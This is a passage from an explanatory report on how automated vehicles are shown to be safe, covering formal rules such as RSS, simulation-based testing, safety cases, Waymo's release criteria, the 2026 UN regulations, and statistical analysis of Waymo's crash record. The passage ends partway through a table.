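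The method also leaves designers to choose between a more comfortable fallback and fewer interruptions. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) explains that the car is more likely to have to use a gentler fallback. A gentle stop takes more room, so the car has to begin it earlier, when the danger is more likely to be a false alarm.

### Traffic law as logic

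Software can predict every legal movement only if someone has written down exactly what is legal. Researchers do this in temporal logic, a formal language for the order and timing of events. *Formal methods to comply with rules* (2023) reviews its use in automated driving. The duty to halt at a stop sign, for example, could read

G( arrive → ( ¬enter U still ) )

G means "at all times", the arrow means "if this, then that", ¬ means "not" and U means "until". The formula means that whenever the car arrives at a stop sign, it must not enter the junction until it has stood still. A computer can check a recorded drive against this formula, and drives in which the recalled driving system rolled through stop signs would fail.

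"Arrive" has to refer to a single instant. If it stayed true while the car was near the line, the formula would require another stop whenever the car moved off, and the car could never enter. "Still" needs a numerical threshold, perhaps less than 0.1 m/s for half a second, because speed sensors are noisy. The formula also omits the duty to give way to crossing traffic, which needs its own formula, and has no exception for a police officer waving the car through.

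Formalising a whole traffic code requires making many decisions that legislators left to common sense. Rules also conflict, for example when a car can clear a path for an ambulance only by crossing a solid line, so someone has to rank them. But outsiders can inspect a ranking written as a formula much more easily than a preference that a neural network has learned from examples.

### Where the proofs stop

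All these proofs start from a list of objects with positions and speeds. If perception has missed a pedestrian, the software has no distance to check. In *Vision Zero*, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye accept that sensing errors, hardware failures and software bugs will still cause crashes. They estimate that if such failures occur in fewer than 1% of dangerous situations, RSS could prevent at least 99% of crashes when added to human-driven cars. They also say that a 1% failure rate in dangerous situations would be far too high for a self-driving car.

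The proposed remedy is to have at least two independent sensing systems detect every object. Suppose each system misses something important in one hour out of 30,000. If the misses are independent, both systems fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours, which is close to the target. But if one in a thousand of the first system's misses has a cause that also makes the second miss, such as dense fog, these shared causes alone produce a joint failure every 30 million hours, about thirty times as often. The argument therefore depends on showing that the misses are independent, which is difficult when shared causes are rare.

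The road surface is another problem for the distance formula. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examined the formula as part of a joint project to validate and improve RSS. Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, funded the work and employed Weast. The paper calculated safe gaps for two cars at 25 m/s (56 mph). The gap was about 40 metres when both cars had good grip, but almost 700 metres when the rear car was on ice and the front car was on a good surface. A car that always left the larger gap would be useless on roads with good grip.

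A car can't easily determine how hard it and the car ahead can brake. Grip can differ between two sets of tyre tracks in the same lane, so the front car may brake on cleared tarmac while the one behind slides on ice. Slopes and bends reduce the available braking. The rear car can't detect whether the car ahead has upgraded brakes, and its own may be wet or overheated.

Koopman and colleagues also found collisions that the formula does not prevent. It compares only where the two vehicles stop, but they can collide before then. Suppose a lorry that can brake at only 4 m/s² is travelling at 20 m/s, and the car behind it, at the same speed, can brake at 8 m/s². With the other values as before, the formula gives a negative number, so the safe gap is zero. But the lorry starts to slow half a second before the car does, and the gap shrinks by 1.9 metres before the car has slowed to the lorry's speed.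 The original proof is correct, but it covers only cases in which the rear car brakes less sharply than the front one. Koopman and colleagues added a term for the other cases.

To handle uncertain conditions, they propose dividing the operational design domain (ODD) into many small regions, such as "dry and flat" or "possible ice on a hill", and proving safety within each. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has chosen the right region. It could use context to decide, slowing down before a bridge in freezing weather, or almost to a stop when a ball rolls into the street. The proofs don't have to account for this uncertainty, but a mistaken choice can still cause a crash.

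Mobileye's researchers had anticipated part of this criticism. Their 2017 paper allows different parameters for wet roads, ice and snow, and in 2018 they suggested that a map built from many cars' data could supply the road conditions. Such a map would help more on a road that is icy along its whole length than on one with a single patch that formed an hour ago.

People who break the rules cause a different kind of failure. Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for relying on others to follow common-sense rules, which they may not do. But their own method normally predicts only legal movements, and Scimex's *Could a new algorithm make self-driving cars accident-proof?* reports the researchers' warning that it works only if human drivers obey the law. The method can predict a wider range of movements for someone who is already breaking the rules, but it can't do this for everybody all the time, because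 any oncoming car could swerve across the centre line, and a car that had to be safe against that could never use a two-way road.

When somebody breaks the rules, the fifth RSS rule requires the car to take evasive action if it can. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) simulated 1,880 emergencies at a T-junction, varying speed, time to collision and road friction. Steering manoeuvres avoided a collision in 81% of cases and reduced the average impact speed to 9.0 km/h, compared with 18.9 km/h for emergency braking alone. The simulations covered only one junction layout, but the result suggests that requiring evasive action is useful, although it will often not prevent a collision.

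Hidden pedestrians are the clearest example of how much a rule's result depends on its assumptions. Suppose the car in the first example passes 1.5 metres from the parked vans, takes 0.5 seconds to respond and brakes at 7 m/s². If nobody behind the vans moves faster than 1.5 m/s, a person who appears will take at least a second to reach the car's path. At up to 16 mph, the car can then always stop short or get to the spot first, in which case the person at worst walks into its side. If people may move at 2 m/s, the limit falls to 8 mph. At 3 m/s, a person can reach the car's path before the car begins to brake, so no speed is low enough.

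It is unclear which pedestrian speeds count as reasonably foreseeable. A review of measurements by the IEEE working group includes an average of 1.5 m/s at one type of crossing, a maximum of 4.6 m/s for people crossing elsewhere, and 12.4 m/s for a runner, which is about the top speed of the fastest sprinter on record. RSS lets the car assume that a hidden pedestrian will not dash into its path. Koopman and colleagues defend some assumption of this kind, because a car that had to allow for a child behind every parked vehicle would bring traffic to a standstill. However, the RSS proof does not cover cases where a child does run out from behind a parked car.

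### Rules around learned planners

Much recent work applies these rules through a safety filter, which is software that checks the output of a planner that learns from data and changes it as little as possible to keep it within set limits. Developers can retrain the planner as often as they like, and the filter stays small enough to analyse.

*SanDRA* (2025) applies the idea to a large language model that makes driving decisions. The software uses the most likely paths of other vehicles to remove options that would break traffic rules, and all their possible movements to remove options that could end in a collision. It computes a fail-safe path in parallel, much as Pek and Althoff do.

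Learned planners often produce several options with a probability for each, such as 60% for passing a stopped lorry and 40% for waiting behind it. If a filter receives only the most probable option and an oncoming car makes passing unsafe, it will search for the safe movement closest to passing, which might leave the self-driving car halfway out of its lane. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) describes a filter that receives all the options and finds the safe path that departs least from the set as a whole. In this example, the filter could have the car wait behind the lorry.

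A filter still depends on perception. A single network that turns sensor data directly into a planned path may not produce a list of objects. The filter then needs a separate perception system, and that system's mistakes affect the filter's decisions.

It also matters who has to give way. Suppose two merging cars will collide unless their combined change in acceleration is at least 2 m/s². A filter could assign each car a change of 1 m/s². If it instead minimizes the weighted sum of the squared changes, with three times as much weight on the first car's, it will assign 0.5 m/s² to the first car and 1.5 m/s² to the second. Both solutions prevent the collision, so safety alone can't determine which is right. *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (2026) calls such weights a "responsibility allocation" and treats finding them as the central question.

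### Not to blame and not harmful

In RSS, a road user is responsible for a crash if they failed to make the proper response. The promise that a compliant car never causes a crash therefore depends on the model designers' definition of causing, and a court may use a different one.

Under the definition, a stationary car is not to blame when somebody drives into it, which is easy to accept. It is harder to accept that a car is not responsible for hitting a pedestrian who steps onto a crossing against a red light when the car is already too close to stop. The car may approach at normal speed without allowing for that possibility, even though a careful driver might slow down for a child at the kerb.

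Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors also describe a crash for which nobody is clearly responsible. A car follows another at a safe distance on a motorway. The front car swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle, and the car behind hits that vehicle. The driver who swerved is not in the collision, and the one behind was entitled to assume that the car ahead had kept its own safe distance. The rule could instead require enough room to stop for a hidden obstacle, about 45 metres at 30 m/s with very good brakes. They rejected this because motorway drivers commonly leave less room, and they accepted some crashes to keep traffic flowing normally.

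If an automated car brakes hard for a shadow and the car behind runs into it, the driver behind is responsible under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), as long as the braking did not exceed the maximum that RSS assumes for the car in front. A developer who measured safety only by RSS responsibility would have no reason to fix the false braking. Under ISO 21448, the same false braking is a hazard that needs a numerical limit.

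The difference can change which of two fleets looks safer. For example, one fleet might injure 100 people a year and be responsible for none of the injuries, while another, driving the same distance on the same roads, injures 40 and is responsible for 5. The first has a perfect record under RSS, but the second does much better on a positive risk balance, perhaps because it slows down near children and leaves extra room for erratic drivers.

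There is still a good case for the responsibility standard. Engineers can check whether a car meets it before the car goes on sale, which they can't do with an injury count. It also lets other road users know what to expect, and no car can make up for every mistake other people make. The fifth rule narrows the difference by requiring the car to prevent crashes that would not be its fault. But, like Waymo's NIEON model, the rule applies only once a situation is dangerous, so it does not cover slowing down in advance.

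Pek and Althoff say one advantage of their method is that, after a collision, the operator can show that someone else broke the traffic rules. This evidence would be valuable to an insurer. A city deciding whether to allow the fleet would also need to know how many people the vehicles are likely to injure, including those who crossed against the light.

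## Scenario tests, simulation and the safety case

Before an automated driving system (ADS) has a crash record, its developer has to decide whether to release it, and a proof about distances and speeds covers only part of what can go wrong. Developers therefore have to predict how safe the system will be, using simulations, tests on closed tracks and supervised driving on public roads. They can rarely drive far enough before release to measure a death rate directly. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed the methods that engineers have proposed for reducing the mileage needed. They found substantial gaps in all of them, and none could fully replace road driving.

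### From recorded traffic to a risk estimate

A scenario is a type of traffic situation, such as another car cutting in. Engineers get some scenarios from experts and crash databases, and others from recordings of everyday driving. Op den Camp and de Gelder explain that each organisation usually collects scenarios for one country or region and stores them in its own format. The EU project SUNRISE has built software that searches several scenario databases at once. Its successor, SYNERGIES, is adding measures of how well the chosen scenarios cover an operational design domain (ODD).

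Engineers make a scenario such as "a car cuts in" runnable on a computer by giving it parameters: the speeds of both cars, the gap between them, and how fast the other car moves sideways. Recordings show how often each combination occurs, and software draws test cases from that distribution. The software has to draw the values together because drivers often cut in 5 metres ahead at 15 mph but almost never at 70 mph. Drawing gaps and speeds separately would overstate the risk.

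The simulator then runs the ADS through the sampled cases and records how often it crashes and how badly. Adding up all the scenarios gives the total risk:

risk = Σ (exposure × crash probability × severity)

The table applies the formula to a hypothetical ADS that encounters only three hazardous scenarios. Exposure here is how often a scenario occurs per mile, and severity is the chance that a crash seriously injures someone.

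| Scenario | Times per million miles | Crash probability | Crashes per million miles | Severity | Serious injuries per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car cuts in | 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.20 | 2% | 0.004 |
| A pedestrian steps out between parked vehicles | 100 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.02 | 20% | 0.004 |
| A lorry has stopped in a fast lane at night | 1 | 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 60% | 0.006 |
| Total | | | 0.23 | | 0.014 |

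This car would crash once every 4.3 million miles and cause a serious injury once every 71 million. Cut-ins account for 87% of its crashes but only 29% of the serious injuries. The stopped lorry accounts for 4% of the crashes and 43% of the serious injuries.

The lorry's figures are also the least certain. If the developer recorded 2 million miles of traffic, the recordings would contain about two stopped lorries, and the true frequency could plausibly be three times as high. The total would then rise from 0.014 to 0.026 serious injuries per million miles. The estimate leaves out scenarios that nobody has recorded, however dangerous, including the unknown hazards that ISO 21448 requires developers to look for.

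Exposure also depends on how the ADS drives. A car that keeps a 40-metre gap will have more vehicles cut in ahead of it than the human drivers in the recordings did.

### Making rare crashes common

Crashes are rare in a realistic simulation too. Suppose 1 in 1,000 cut-ins is very tight, and the car crashes in a tenth of those and in none of the others. The crash rate is then 1 in 10,000 cut-ins, as in the table. A simulator that copied real traffic would average one crash per 10,000 runs, but any given 10,000 runs could easily produce none or three, so an estimate based on them would be almost worthless.

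Importance sampling solves this by running the dangerous cases more often and correcting for it. If engineers make half of the 10,000 cut-ins tight, the car will crash about 500 times. Tight cut-ins are 500 times as common in this simulation as on the road, so each crash counts as 1/500 of a crash. The estimated crash rate is still 1 in 10,000, but its margin of error is roughly 4% because it comes from 500 crashes instead of one.

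The method works well if the engineers know which situations are dangerous. Suppose the car also has a perception fault that makes it crash in one in 10,000 of the ordinary cut-ins, which doubles the true crash probability. The test includes only 5,000 ordinary cut-ins, so there is a 61% chance that the fault causes no crash in them.

*TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source traffic simulator from the University of Michigan that uses this approach. The simulator learns ordinary traffic from large sets of recordings, then adds "adversities", each with a trigger, a behaviour and a probability. For example, a driver who comes within 20 metres of a vehicle moving at least 5 m/s more slowly may run into it. A machine-learning method adjusts how often adversities occur as the traffic develops. The researchers say this makes estimating a crash rate 1,000 to 100,000 times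 faster.

The researchers tested Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. In one simulated drive, a car cut in sharply and Autoware braked to a complete stop. When the other car had gone, Autoware pulled away so slowly that a vehicle behind ran into it. The driver behind was mainly at fault, but the researchers conclude that Autoware's caution contributed. A library of fixed scenarios would probably have missed this crash, because the crash required two unlikely events in a row.

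Running about 6,000 episodes took 936 hours on several cloud computers and gave an estimated crash rate of 4.16 × 10⁻³ per mile, or one crash every 240 miles. That is about 2,000 times the average human driver's rate, estimated at 1.86 × 10⁻⁶ per mile, or one crash every 538,000 miles.

In these runs Autoware's planner received perfect information about the traffic lights and every surrounding object. The estimate therefore leaves out the effects of missed pedestrians, vehicles detected late, and red lights misclassified as green. This hardly affects the conclusion about Autoware, since perception errors would probably have made a poor result worse. It would matter much more for a planner that did well. If a planner crashed once every million miles with perfect perception, a regulator would learn very little from that about how it would perform in a real car.

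The comparison with human drivers is also rough, because a simulator can register every contact, while many minor human crashes never reach official records. Sun and colleagues give no margin of error and do not compare their estimate with Autoware's record on real roads. These problems are too small to explain a gap of 2,000, but they could easily reverse the result for a system about as safe as a human driver.

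### Checking the simulator

A small error in a simulator can change whether a simulated drive ends in a crash. Suppose a simulated car brakes from 30 mph at 7 m/s² and stops just short of a pedestrian. If the simulator overstates braking by about 5%, the real car would hit that person at about 7 mph. An error of this size would not change the outcome of most simulated drives, because they don't come close to a collision, but it can distort the crash rate, which depends on the few that do.

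Engineers check for such errors by repeating some of the simulated tests with a real car on a track and comparing speeds, distances and detections. A simulator that matches the car on dry tarmac may not match it in rain, so they have to repeat the comparison across the conditions for which they want to use the simulator. Sensors are harder to model than brakes, because the model has to reproduce how spray scatters a laser pulse or how low sun washes out a camera image. People are even harder to model, and if every simulated driver brakes to make room for the ADS, it will look safer than it is.

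Op den Camp and de Gelder propose that developers also validate the rest of the process, including the scenario database, the software that selects and samples scenarios, and the dummies and measuring equipment on the test track. An accurate simulator can still produce wrong results if the database contains too few cyclists.

### The safety case

A safety case explains why a particular set of tests, and the number of them run, is enough to show that a car is safe. The test results do not show this by themselves. A safety case starts with a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. Engineers often draw it as a tree, using a standard set of symbols called Goal Structuring Notation.

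One branch of an invented safety case for a robotaxi might read as follows:

- Main claim: the robotaxi is acceptably safe on the streets of one city at up to 35 mph.
- Smaller claim: it detects pedestrians who step out between parked vehicles early enough.
- Argument: the risk target allows one late detection in every 10,000 encounters. The measured rate is lower, and the test encounters resemble those in the city.
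- Evidence: in 80,000 recorded encounters, the car detected the pedestrian late twice. A separate team checked the labels.
- Counter-evidence: both late detections involved wheelchair users, who appeared in only 400 of the encounters.

The overall rate of one in 40,000 easily meets the target, but the rate for wheelchair users is one in 200, which is 50 times worse than the target. The developer can retrain the network and test it on many more wheelchair users, or make the car pass parked vehicles more slowly. It could also argue that the average is what counts. The main advantage of a safety case over a folder of test reports is that the developer would have to write that argument down, where an assessor can object to it.

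### What UL 4600 requires

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard now in its third edition, specifies what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle has to address, including risk analysis, testing, software tools, data quality, people who interact with the vehicle, and maintenance. Developers have to log hazards but may use any reasonable method to find them. The standard also includes long lists of prompts for things developers might overlook.

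The standard also specifies the minimum evidence for some claims. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) gives an example from the draft that went to a vote. A developer who claimed that perception worked acceptably had to report at least how often it missed real objects and how often it detected objects that weren't there. The draft set no maximum for either rate.

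UL's *Intent and key principles* explains that the standard contains no pass/fail criteria for safety, no acceptable level of risk and no requirements for ethical decisions about release. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case. As Koopman and Widen point out, the standard defines "safe" as having acceptable risk "as defined by the safety case", so whoever writes the case also defines what "safe" means.

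The safety case has to remain valid after release. UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether the case's claims still hold on the road. If the invented case assumes that a pedestrian steps out once every 10,000 miles, the company could count how often this happens. A rate of once every 4,000 miles in a new district would undermine the case even if nobody had been hurt. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that developers often don't explain how an indicator contributes to safety. They propose a second set of indicators to check whether the first set is working.

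### Waymo's twelve criteria

The most detailed public example of a release decision comes from Waymo. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written by a team at the company, sets out twelve criteria that Waymo applies to each new version of its system before release.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design limits and foreseeable misuse, and whether engineers have dealt with every cause above its risk target |
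| Cybersecurity | How difficult an attack would be and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its tests, and the risk from any that has not |
| Collision avoidance testing | How the system compares with a reference driver in conflicts that other road users start |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity, compared with human drivers |
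| Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded cars, slow driving and delays to other vehicles |
| Rules of the road | Performance on traffic rules that engineers have turned into testable requirements |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists, using results from all the criteria |
| High severity | Coverage of situations likely to cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
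| Conservative severity estimates | Each software bug, judged by the worst result it could plausibly have |
| Risk management | Gaps between intended and expected behaviour, and whether staff resolve serious ones on time |
| Field safety | Problems that appear in service, with the power to suspend part or all of it |

Collision avoidance testing is closest to the scenario method above. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo runs the new software through each simulated scenario, scores it for collisions and serious injuries, and combines the results. The reference driver is NIEON, the model of a driver who never looks away. Waymo grades the software on groups of scenarios, so it can do worse than NIEON in one scenario and still pass if it does better in similar ones.

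Predicted collision risk combines real collisions with simulated ones. For example, if a test driver took over just before a possible crash, engineers can simulate what the car would have done alone. Waymo also compares the new version with earlier ones to see whether anything got worse. The criterion on impeded progress covers part of what Koopman and Widen found missing from older standards, because a stopped car can delay others without hitting anything.

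Senior staff at Waymo weigh the twelve results by judgement, because Favarò and colleagues consider a full numerical sum of such different risks unachievable at present. No criterion formally outranks the others, although single events have blocked or restricted releases in the past.

Three levels of staff take part in the decision. Each method has an owner, who proposes targets and writes a report on the new version. A steering committee of senior managers reviews the reports and makes a recommendation. A safety board, which approves the targets before the evaluation begins, then makes the decision.

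The board can attach conditions to its approval, such as leaving dense fog out of the ODD, introducing the software gradually, capping the fleet's total mileage, or allowing more miles in some cities than in others. A mileage cap limits how many people could be hurt if the prediction is wrong. For the invented ADS above, a cap of 10 million miles would limit expected serious injuries to 0.14, or to 1.4 if the true risk were ten times as high.

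Favarò and colleagues publish no targets, so another company could adopt all twelve criteria, compare its cars with a mediocre driver instead of NIEON, and release a much more dangerous system. The researchers argue that industry and regulators should agree on minimum benchmarks, but only after settling which measures to use. They also warn that the criteria are not sufficient without the processes behind them. Waymo acknowledges in *Safe to Deploy*, a post about the criteria, that the industry has no consensus on how to build the case for release.

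### The UN rules of June 2026

UN Regulation No. 185 and its companion text, a Global Technical Regulation, apply a similar approach to government approval. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group told delegates that both texts rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the manufacturer's safety management system, its safety case, and in-service monitoring.

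UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* outlines the main duties. Manufacturers need audited safety management systems that cover the whole life of the ADS, and they must show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible. After release, they must monitor and report the system's performance, and each vehicle must record safety-relevant data.

Op den Camp and de Gelder's analysis of the older UN Regulation 157 helps explain the move away from fixed pass marks. A minimum following distance is easy to test, because the car either keeps it or does not. A ban on foreseeable and preventable collisions needs an argument about which collisions those are. A requirement to drive steadily enough not to confuse other people has no agreed measure, so the manufacturer can only describe how the car behaves and let the authority check a sample. City driving has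 many more requirements of the last two kinds than motorway lane-keeping.

Fixed tests are also weak because a manufacturer that knows the exact speed and position of the dummy can tune its software to the test. But without fixed tests, two authorities may judge the same safety case differently. Delegates are drafting guidance to reduce such differences.

Regulation No. 185 will take effect around 30 January 2027, when the objection period announced by the United Nations ends, unless too many member countries object. UN News had expected it to take effect about a month after its adoption. Countries that apply the regulation will recognise each other's approvals, so one authority's judgement of a safety case can allow a system to be sold in many countries.

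The Global Technical Regulation has no comparable date. It falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech (2026), a law firm's blog, describes such texts as non-binding templates. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says each country is expected to begin a process for adopting all or part of the text, and to give its reasons in writing if it can't. China has told delegates that its own rules build on the draft and add more detail.

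Adopting the text would be a bigger change for the United States than for Europe. European authorities approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles to the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, without prior federal approval. Those standards mainly cover conventional features such as brakes and airbags. In May 2026, no federal safety rule for ADSs was in force, so a company that met the existing standards did not have to show NHTSA a safety case. NHTSA can investigate and require a recall if a vehicle breaks a standard or has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk, but it usually acts after release, in response to a pattern of incidents.

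The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international motoring federation, welcomes the rules as a beginning but not as "definitive validation" of the technology. Work on amendments has already started. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed that manufacturers should have an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

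### When the developer writes the argument

A developer that writes its own safety case also chooses the scenarios, the simulator, the reference driver and the targets, and it may have spent billions of dollars on the system it is judging. The result can be misleading even if everyone is honest. An engineer who has to support the claim that the car detects pedestrians will look for tests that support it, and may never divide the 80,000 encounters by type of pedestrian.

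Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) describe in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* how this happens when a company leaves the argument until the end and builds it around whatever evidence it already has. They find the habit widespread in the car industry and note that the same bias has led to severe incidents in aviation. The best-known example is probably the British Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the danger. A public review in 2009 found that the people preparing the case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown for over 30 years.

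Loba and colleagues recommend starting the argument while the system is still a concept and revising it with every change to the design. A gap found early is easier to fix by changing the car, while a team that finds one a week before launch will be under pressure to explain it away. Starting early does not remove the incentive to reach a favourable conclusion.

Waymo has tried to address the bias. Certified safety experts who had not developed or carried out the company's safety methods led the team that wrote its safety case. The owners of those methods then checked the descriptions, and another reviewer looked for bias. This is better than having engineers assess themselves, but that reviewer is also internal, and the same board approves both the targets and the release. Setting targets in advance stops the board from lowering them after a bad result, but it can still choose easy ones.

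Outsiders can do little to check a company's safety claims. Sun and colleagues could test Autoware because anyone can download it, but they could not have done the same with Waymo's software. Without Waymo's targets, outsiders also cannot tell how close a release came to failing. Companies have some good reasons for secrecy, since a complete safety case could help competitors and show attackers where the system is weak. Those reasons justify keeping the safety case from the public, but not from a regulator, who can review it in confidence as the UN rules provide.

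A regulator who reads the case still depends on the manufacturer's choice of tests. In April 2026 SAE proposed a partial remedy, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises. An assessor could name scenarios missing from the manufacturer's evidence, request tests of them and decide how to vary the conditions. Such an assessor might have asked about wheelchair users. The proposal would work only if authorities employ people who know enough to identify missing scenarios, and the manufacturer would still run many of the tests.

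The companies' best reply is that they can eventually check their predictions against real crashes. Waymo compares its crash data with what it predicted before release. How quickly this exposes a mistake depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose every crash probability in the table for the invented ADS is really ten times as high. The expected number of crashes in its first million miles would then be 2.3 instead of 0.23, with a 90% chance of at least one. But if only the figure for the stopped lorry is ten times too low, the expected number rises to just 0.32. Nobody could detect that increase in a million miles, yet the rate of serious injuries would be almost five times what the company predicted.

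## Crash records from public roads

Once an automated driving system (ADS) is in service, researchers can count its crashes instead of predicting them. Minor collisions add up within weeks, but deaths are so rare that even the largest driverless fleet has only just driven far enough for anyone to draw conclusions about them.

### How many miles it takes

Suppose a fleet causes λ deaths per mile on average. If the deaths are independent of one another, its chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−λn). A dangerous fleet can therefore have a clean record through luck, but such luck becomes less likely as the miles add up. The chance falls to 5% when

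e^(−λn) = 0.05, or n = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

After n miles without a death, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that the true death rate is below 3/n per mile. They call this the rule of three.

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND report (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), applied this reasoning to the 2013 American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. It found that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no more deadly than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The report concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving before release.

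The 275 million miles are a minimum because they assume no deaths. Each death raises the number of miles required, as the table shows for the 2025 rate of 1.10.

| Deaths in the record | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.10 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 272 million |
| 1 | 431 million |
| 2 | 572 million |
| 3 | 705 million |

Measuring the death rate takes more miles than showing that it lies below a limit. To estimate a rate like that of human drivers to within 20%, researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles. If the fleet's death rate were 20% lower than that of human drivers, it would need 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing any improvement. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so the same test for a 20% lower injury rate would take 161 million miles.

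In 2016 these distances looked out of reach. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had driven 1.3 million miles in six years. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, and it now adds more than 4 million a week, so it could cover RAND's distance again in about 16 months. But Kalra and Paddock's main conclusion still holds, because Waymo drove nearly all of those miles after it had deployed driverless cars among the public, so they could not have informed the decision to deploy them.

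### Deaths in crashes involving Waymo

Waymo's cars have been involved in at least two fatal crashes. On 19 January 2025, a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph hit several vehicles stopped at a San Francisco junction, including an empty Waymo, and a 27-year-old man died (Humanoid Liability, *Waymo 2025 incident tracker*). In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of an empty Waymo that had yielded to a pedestrian while turning right, and another car then struck the motorcyclist and drove off (Boing Boing, *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona*, 2025). The police gave a similar account of the Waymo's part in the crash (Hoodline, *Motorcyclist fatally injured in collision involving Waymo self driving car*, 2025). An OECD incident database entry, *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Injuries and Disrupt Emergency Services in U.S. Cities* (2026), also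 mentions a fatal collision, which could be one of these two or a later one.

Waymo's software does not appear to have caused either death, but both crashes still belong in the count because statistics on human drivers also include people who were hit while waiting at a red light. Comparing the two fatal crashes with the national rate of 1.10 would also be wrong, because that rate counts deaths. A crash that kills one person may involve three vehicles, so the average vehicle is involved in fatal crashes more often than the rate suggests.

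A better comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, counted 4,895 drivers involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles of ordinary streets in and around four of Waymo's cities, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

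If Waymo were only as safe as those drivers, it would have a 6% chance of being in two or fewer fatal crashes. If there had been a third, the chance of three or fewer would be 15%. The record so far points towards fewer deaths, but not strongly enough to meet the usual 5% standard. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately because it says it hasn't driven enough miles.

### Fifty-eight expected, three observed

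The evidence is much stronger for injuries. Waymo reports that through June 2026 its cars had 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death (55 fewer) than it calculates human drivers would have had over the same distance. They also had 82% fewer crashes with any injury (841 fewer) and 82% fewer in which an airbag went off in any vehicle (357 fewer).

These figures imply the underlying counts. If 55 fewer crashes is a 95% reduction, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes, and Waymo had 3. The same arithmetic gives about 1,024 expected injury crashes and 183 observed.

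Three is a small count, and chance could easily have made it one or six. The exact 95% Poisson interval for the long-run average runs from 0.62 to 8.8 crashes. A fleet averaging 0.62 would have three or more crashes only 2.5% of the time, and a fleet averaging 8.8 would have three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both ends by 58 puts Waymo's true rate between 1% and 15% of the human rate, a reduction of 85% to 99%.

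Waymo is therefore almost certainly much safer than the benchmark by this measure. The record does not yet establish the tenfold reduction that Families for Safe Streets wants, because a fleet exactly ten times safer than human drivers would have three or fewer such crashes about 17% of the time. Three more crashes would have lowered the reported reduction from 95% to 90%. Waymo also leaves a crash out of this category until it can obtain the police report, so a few missing reports could noticeably change the figure.

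Waymo's city-by-city figures imply that one of the three crashes happened in the Phoenix area and two around San Francisco. Waymo classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone involved, so two of the three are probably the fatal crashes described above. If so, other people's driving caused most of Waymo's serious crashes, and even a perfect driver would have been in some of them.

The counts are far less informative for a single city. The table gives the chance that a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had as few serious crashes as Waymo did.

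| Area | Million miles | Expected serious crashes | Observed | Chance of so few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 9.5 | 1 | under 0.1% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 33 | 2 | under 0.1% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10 | 0 | under 0.1% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0 | 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0 | 15% |

Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but a fleet that drove no better than people would have had about a one-in-seven chance of having none there. The 95% interval for zero crashes extends to 3.7, so the data are also compatible with a serious-crash rate almost twice the human one. Waymo would need to drive about 13.6 million miles in Atlanta without a serious crash to rule out the human rate. Until then, less severe crashes are a better guide. Over the miles Waymo has driven in Atlanta, human drivers would have had about 56 injury crashes, and Waymo had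 7.

The reductions also vary by type of crash. The table compares Waymo's latest figures for injury crashes with those in an earlier paper by Waymo researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). The earlier paper covered 56.7 million miles, and Human Progress quotes its percentages.

| Type of injury crash | Expected | Observed | Reduction, June 2026 | Reduction at 56.7 million miles |
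|---|---|---|---|---|
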